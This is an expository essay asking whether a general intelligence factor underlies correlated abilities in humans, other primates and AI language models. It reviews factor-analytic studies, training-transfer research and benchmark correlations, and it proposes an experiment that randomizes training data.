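AI models that do well on one test usually do well on most others, and the same is true of people, though contrasts like the one between Astra's grid games and its robot control attract attention. Whether this pattern is evidence for a single general ability, as it seems to be, depends on why the scores rise together.

### The general factor in people

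In 1904, the psychologist Charles Spearman noticed that people who did well on one mental test tended to do well on others, even when the tests seemed to have little in common. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, describes how researchers have since found this pattern, called the positive manifold, in many populations and sets of tests. Spearman explained it by a general factor, g. One common way to extract it is as follows:

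1. Give many people the same tests, and rescale the scores so that every test has the same average and spread.
2. Calculate the correlation between each pair of tests. It is 1 if the scores rise together perfectly and 0 if they are unrelated.
3. Find the weighted sum of the tests that accounts for as much as possible of the variation in scores. This sum is the first principal component, and each person's value on it is an estimate of g.

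If there are n tests and every pair has the same correlation r, the first component accounts for a share of the variance equal to

(1 + (n − 1)r)/n.

If ten tests all correlate with each other at 0.4, the first principal component accounts for 4.6/10, or 46%, of the variance in scores. If the tests were unrelated, it would account for 10%. In people, it typically accounts for 40–60%. Estimates of g, the general factor, from different sets of tests correlate at above 0.95, and g predicts success at school and work.

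Godfrey Thomson pointed out in 1916 that none of this requires a single mechanism. Suppose the mind has 1,000 unrelated abilities of equal importance, and each test draws on a random 400 of them. Any two tests then share about 160 abilities, so their scores correlate at 160/400 = 0.4. Ten such tests produce a first component that accounts for 46% of the variance, as in the example above, even though this imaginary mind is a pure ensemble of unrelated abilities.

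Two newer theories also explain the correlation between abilities without assuming a single cause. Process overlap theory holds that different tests depend on some of the same processes, such as keeping information in mind and ignoring distractions. Mutualism holds that abilities help each other grow. For example, a child with a large vocabulary follows mathematics lessons more easily, and learning mathematics may in turn improve the child's reasoning.

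The general factor (g) also describes only how people differ. If everyone had an equally good general learning method, it would contribute nothing to g, because it wouldn't make anyone score higher than anyone else. Illness or poor schooling could contribute to g by lowering some people's scores on every test, even though neither is part of how intelligence works.

### Practice that doesn't carry over

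If one mechanism produced all these abilities and practice strengthened it, practising one skill should improve the others. In 1980, Anders Ericsson and his colleagues described a student who had practised repeating strings of digits for about 230 hours. His limit rose from seven digits to 79, partly because he learned to treat groups of digits as running times. When the researchers switched to letters, he could repeat only about six.

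In 2016, the psychologists Giovanni Sala and Fernand Gobet combined the results of many studies and found that children who took chess lessons improved in school subjects and mental tests by about a third of a standard deviation, enough to move an average child to roughly the 63rd percentile. But hardly any of the studies had compared chess with another engaging activity, so the gain might have come from the excitement of a new programme. In a 2020 analysis of 54 studies of music lessons, they found that the benefits disappeared in well-designed experiments. Training in working memory, the ability to hold and use information briefly, improves performance on similar memory tasks. But in a 2019 review of several kinds of training, Sala, Gobet and their colleagues estimated that the average benefit for unrelated abilities was about zero after allowing for placebo effects and unpublished failures.

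Abilities can correlate across people even when practising one doesn't improve the others. Suppose skill at a task equals learning speed times hours spent practising that task. Ana has a speed of 1 and Ben has a speed of 2, and each spends 100 hours on chess and 100 on the piano. Ana reaches 100 in both and Ben reaches 200 in both, so the two skills rise together. If Ana then practises chess for another 100 hours, her chess reaches 200 but her piano stays at 100. The correlation comes from learning speed, which practice doesn't change.

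A fixed general learning speed would fit the compact hypothesis, which allows for poor transfer between skills that share little content, such as chess and Go. But good health or good teaching could have the same effect as learning speed in the example, and these would fit an ensemble equally well. The results are clearer evidence against the idea that learning any demanding subject makes a person better at thinking in general. They are also a problem for mutualism, unless abilities improve each other too slowly for the effect to appear during a training course.

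Schooling lasts much longer than these courses and covers many subjects. In 2018, Stuart Ritchie and Elliot Tucker-Drob estimated that each additional year of schooling raises IQ by one to five points. However, an earlier study by Ritchie and other colleagues suggested that education improves particular skills measured by the tests, not g. Most training studies measure what people can do afterwards, not how quickly they learn something new, so they could miss it if training helped people learn faster.

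### People and other primates

Many theories attribute human intelligence to one special adaptation, such as grammar or the ability to understand other minds. Cantlon and Piantadosi (2024) object in *Uniquely human intelligence arose from expanded information capacity* that such an adaptation wouldn't explain why people also do better than other animals on simple tests of memory and learning. In one test, an animal sees three wooden objects and finds food under the odd one out. The number of trials needed to reach 90% accuracy varies widely across species.

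| Learner | Trials |
|---|---|
| Monkeys | 3,508 |
| Chimpanzees | 2,208 |
| Children aged 3–5 | 203 |
| Children aged 6 | 96 |

Cats and raccoons were still guessing after 4,800 trials. On another task, telling sequences apart, people needed 30 trials to reach 90% and macaques needed 400. On one memory test, monkeys forget roughly three times as fast as people, and pigeons roughly three times as fast as monkeys.

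Cantlon and Piantadosi propose that evolution increased how much information the whole mind can store and pass between its parts, mainly by packing more neurons into the cortex. They argue that this increase can produce abilities that look entirely new. For example, a learner that can hold only three items sees at most ABA, so it can't notice the repetition in ABAB, while one that can hold four can discover the rule and apply it to longer sequences.

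This account fits a comparison of a young child and a young bonobo, both trained from infancy to use a keyboard of symbols. Over nine months, the child's average utterance grew from 1.91 to 3.19 units of meaning, while the bonobo's stayed at about 1.15. The bonobo had some grasp of word order, since he understood the difference between putting water in the coke and putting coke in the water. But he had trouble with requests that named two things at once, such as giving someone both the peas and the sweet potatoes.

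The breadth of the human advantage is good evidence against a separate inherited adaptation for each distinctively human skill. It also fits the small size of the genome, since a longer period of producing neurons before birth takes far less information to specify than a set of new mental tools. But the theory is about how much the mind can process, and extra capacity could help a mind that uses one method or many. If a chimpanzee's mind is an ensemble of methods, enlarging every part would also produce an advantage across the board.

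Capacity may not explain the whole difference in learning speed either. The youngest children in the table needed about one-eleventh as many trials as the chimpanzees. The human brain is roughly three times as large as a chimpanzee's, which would only halve the data needed, approximately, if brains followed the corrected scaling law for language models. Brains may follow a different law, but the children also had language and years of experience with toys and adults' questions. Cantlon and Piantadosi accept that instruction explains part of the children's speed. They also acknowledge that capacity is hard to measure directly, so the theory is hard to test independently of the performance it is meant to explain.

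### The general factor in AI models

Researchers looked for a general factor (g) in machines before language models became prominent. *AI Generality and Spearman's Law of Diminishing Returns* (Hernández-Orallo, 2019) analysed programs from a 2015 competition involving many video games, and very simple programs acting in worlds run by cellular automata. Scores on different tasks tended to rise together. Spearman had found that the average correlation between tests was 0.78 in a group of low ability but 0.47 in a group of normal ability, which suggested that g matters less as ability grows. Among the artificial agents, the correlations did not fall as ability grew.

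A correlation between tasks describes a whole population, so it can't be used to measure how general any one system is. By 2021, Hernández-Orallo and his colleagues had developed a measure for single systems, based on how success falls as tasks get harder. A system counts as general if it solves nearly everything up to some level of difficulty and nearly nothing beyond it. One that solves some hard problems but fails many easy ones counts as specialised, even if its average score is the same.

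Language models show a strong general factor. Krakauer cites an analysis of 591 models by David Ilić and Gilles Gignac, in which it accounted for about 66% of the variance. They preferred to call it general achievement, because the tests seemed to measure acquired knowledge more than the ability to solve new problems. In Krakauer's own analysis of 19 models on five tests of knowledge, mathematics, science and coding, the first component accounted for 90% of the variance. Part of that share reflects general progress, since newer models are better at everything. After he removed the trend over time, the average correlation was 0.71 and the share fell to 77%, which is the value expected if all five tests were equally correlated, (1 + 4 × 0.71)/5 = 0.77.

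Krakauer also removed the general factor. Most of the remaining correlations were negative, with an average of −0.24, which he interprets as specialisation hidden beneath the general factor. But the general factor weights the five scores almost equally, so subtracting it forces the remainders to add up to about zero. This alone produces an average correlation of about −0.25, so the negative average is no evidence of specialisation. The exceptions are more informative: competition mathematics still correlated with advanced science (0.59), and school mathematics with coding (0.53).

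His other evidence for specialisation is that the first component explained less of the variance among later models. On four of the tests, it explained 92% among models released between March 2023 and March 2024, but 64% among those released from September 2024, when models trained to reason at length began to appear. The later group contained only four models, and with four models and four tests, even random scores would give the first component at least a third of the variance. The later models may also have been more alike, with several close to the maximum on some tests, and correlations shrink when scores vary less. Arthur Jensen made a similar objection to Spearman's finding that g matters less among abler people.

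The general factor is smaller in a broader collection of tests, but still dominant. The research organisation Epoch AI combines scores from dozens of benchmarks into its Capabilities Index. Its *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* reports that the first component accounts for about half the variance in the underlying scores. In a separate comparison, Epoch AI found that the median correlation between models' rankings was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category and 0.68 for benchmarks in different categories. So a model's rank on a mathematics test predicts its rank on a coding test almost as well as it predicts its rank on another mathematics test.

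### Where models' abilities diverge

The same analysis found a possible second component, though it was only just distinguishable from noise. Models that scored high on it were good at using computers and carrying out long tasks, but comparatively weak at vision and mathematics. The top five were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, hence the name "Claudiness". Anthropic had concentrated on coding and on models that act for their users. If improving one ability improved every other equally, that focus should not have produced this uneven profile.

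The profile has partly lasted. Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) finds that recent Claude models still do better at software engineering than expected from their overall index. In mathematics, Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 scored within a point of their overall index, while earlier versions fell further short. Anthropic may have trained these models on more mathematics, or progress elsewhere may have carried over, but we can't tell which from the scores.

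Other studies have found different numbers of factors. *ADELE technical blog* cites one that found three (reasoning, comprehension and language modelling), and attributes such disagreements to changes in the models studied and a limited choice of benchmarks. A study that doesn't test robot control, for example, can't show whether it is a separate skill.

A model's abilities on different tasks can be perfectly correlated and still be very uneven, because a correlation doesn't depend on the overall level of scores. METR, which evaluates AI systems, measures a model's time horizon, meaning the time a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes half the time. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) found horizons of 50 to more than 200 minutes in software, science questions and mathematics contests, doubling every two to six months. Horizons were 40 to 100 times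 shorter for using a computer by looking at the screen. The data were noisy and the absolute figures are now out of date, but METR still expects horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across economically valuable tasks.

If a horizon doubles every four months, a 40- to 100-fold gap is a delay of about two years. Two abilities could therefore improve at the same rate and produce a strong general factor while a model remained far better at one than the other. Such gaps could appear in a simple general learner that had less suitable data for some tasks, or in an ensemble with some less developed parts.

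### Bigger models get more of everything

In a school with pupils aged 5 to 18, shoe size correlates with vocabulary because older children have bigger feet and know more words. Model size could similarly explain the general factor in AI models. A developer that trains a larger model usually gives it more text about law, chemistry and cooking. The larger model then does better in all three subjects, even if learning chemistry doesn't help it with law.

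Truong, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Scaling Laws*, analysed 6,612 saved versions of models with 4 million to 1 billion parameters, trained on 25 mixtures of data. Estimated ability rose in proportion to the logarithm of training compute on all ten benchmarks, and most abilities correlated strongly with one another. Compute varied so much across these models that strong correlations should appear even without transfer between tasks.

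Removing the trend over time, as Krakauer did, doesn't solve the problem. Two companies may release models on the same day after spending very different amounts on training, and the more expensive model will probably do better on all kinds of tasks. Epoch AI itself warns that differences in compute and release date affect its correlations.

Epoch AI distinguishes two possible worlds. In the "deep" world, one underlying ability determines performance on tasks that seem unrelated. In the "contingent" world, developers have to work on each ability separately, but do so because customers want them all. Epoch AI suggests testing models on an unusual benchmark they haven't trained on, to see whether scores on it follow the general factor. A strong correlation would be good evidence of transfer, since the models couldn't have practiced those tasks directly. But outsiders don't know what the training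 data contained, so they can't be sure which tasks are unusual for a model.

Researchers could avoid this difficulty by choosing the training data at random:

1. Take 20 subjects and prepare ordinary text that contains as little as possible about any of them.
2. Train 100 models of the same size on the same total amount of text. For each model, toss a coin for each subject to decide whether to replace some of the ordinary text with material on that subject.
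3. Test every model on all 20 subjects.
4. Teach every model a further subject that none of them has studied, and count the examples each one needs.

Some models would get extra data in more subjects than others, but the coin tosses would be independent, so a model with extra chemistry data would be no more likely than the rest to have extra law data. If nothing transferred, scores in different subjects would be roughly unrelated and the general factor would almost vanish. If models with extra chemistry data also did better at law, learning chemistry must have helped with law. Existing experiments on transfer between training domains resemble a small part of this design, but usually compare only a few subjects at a time.

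Step 4 would help distinguish the compact and ensemble hypotheses, as described earlier, because the new subject would overlap more with some models' training than with others'. Counting examples would also detect faster learning, which most studies of chess and music lessons weren't designed to find.

An easier first test could use the models that Truong and colleagues analysed. Researchers could compare only models with the same size and amount of training, then check whether the data mixtures that help most on one benchmark also help on the others. If they do, the result would be hard to interpret, because a mixture may contain better text on every subject. If the correlations between benchmarks largely disappeared, differences in compute would probably explain most of the general factor in those models.
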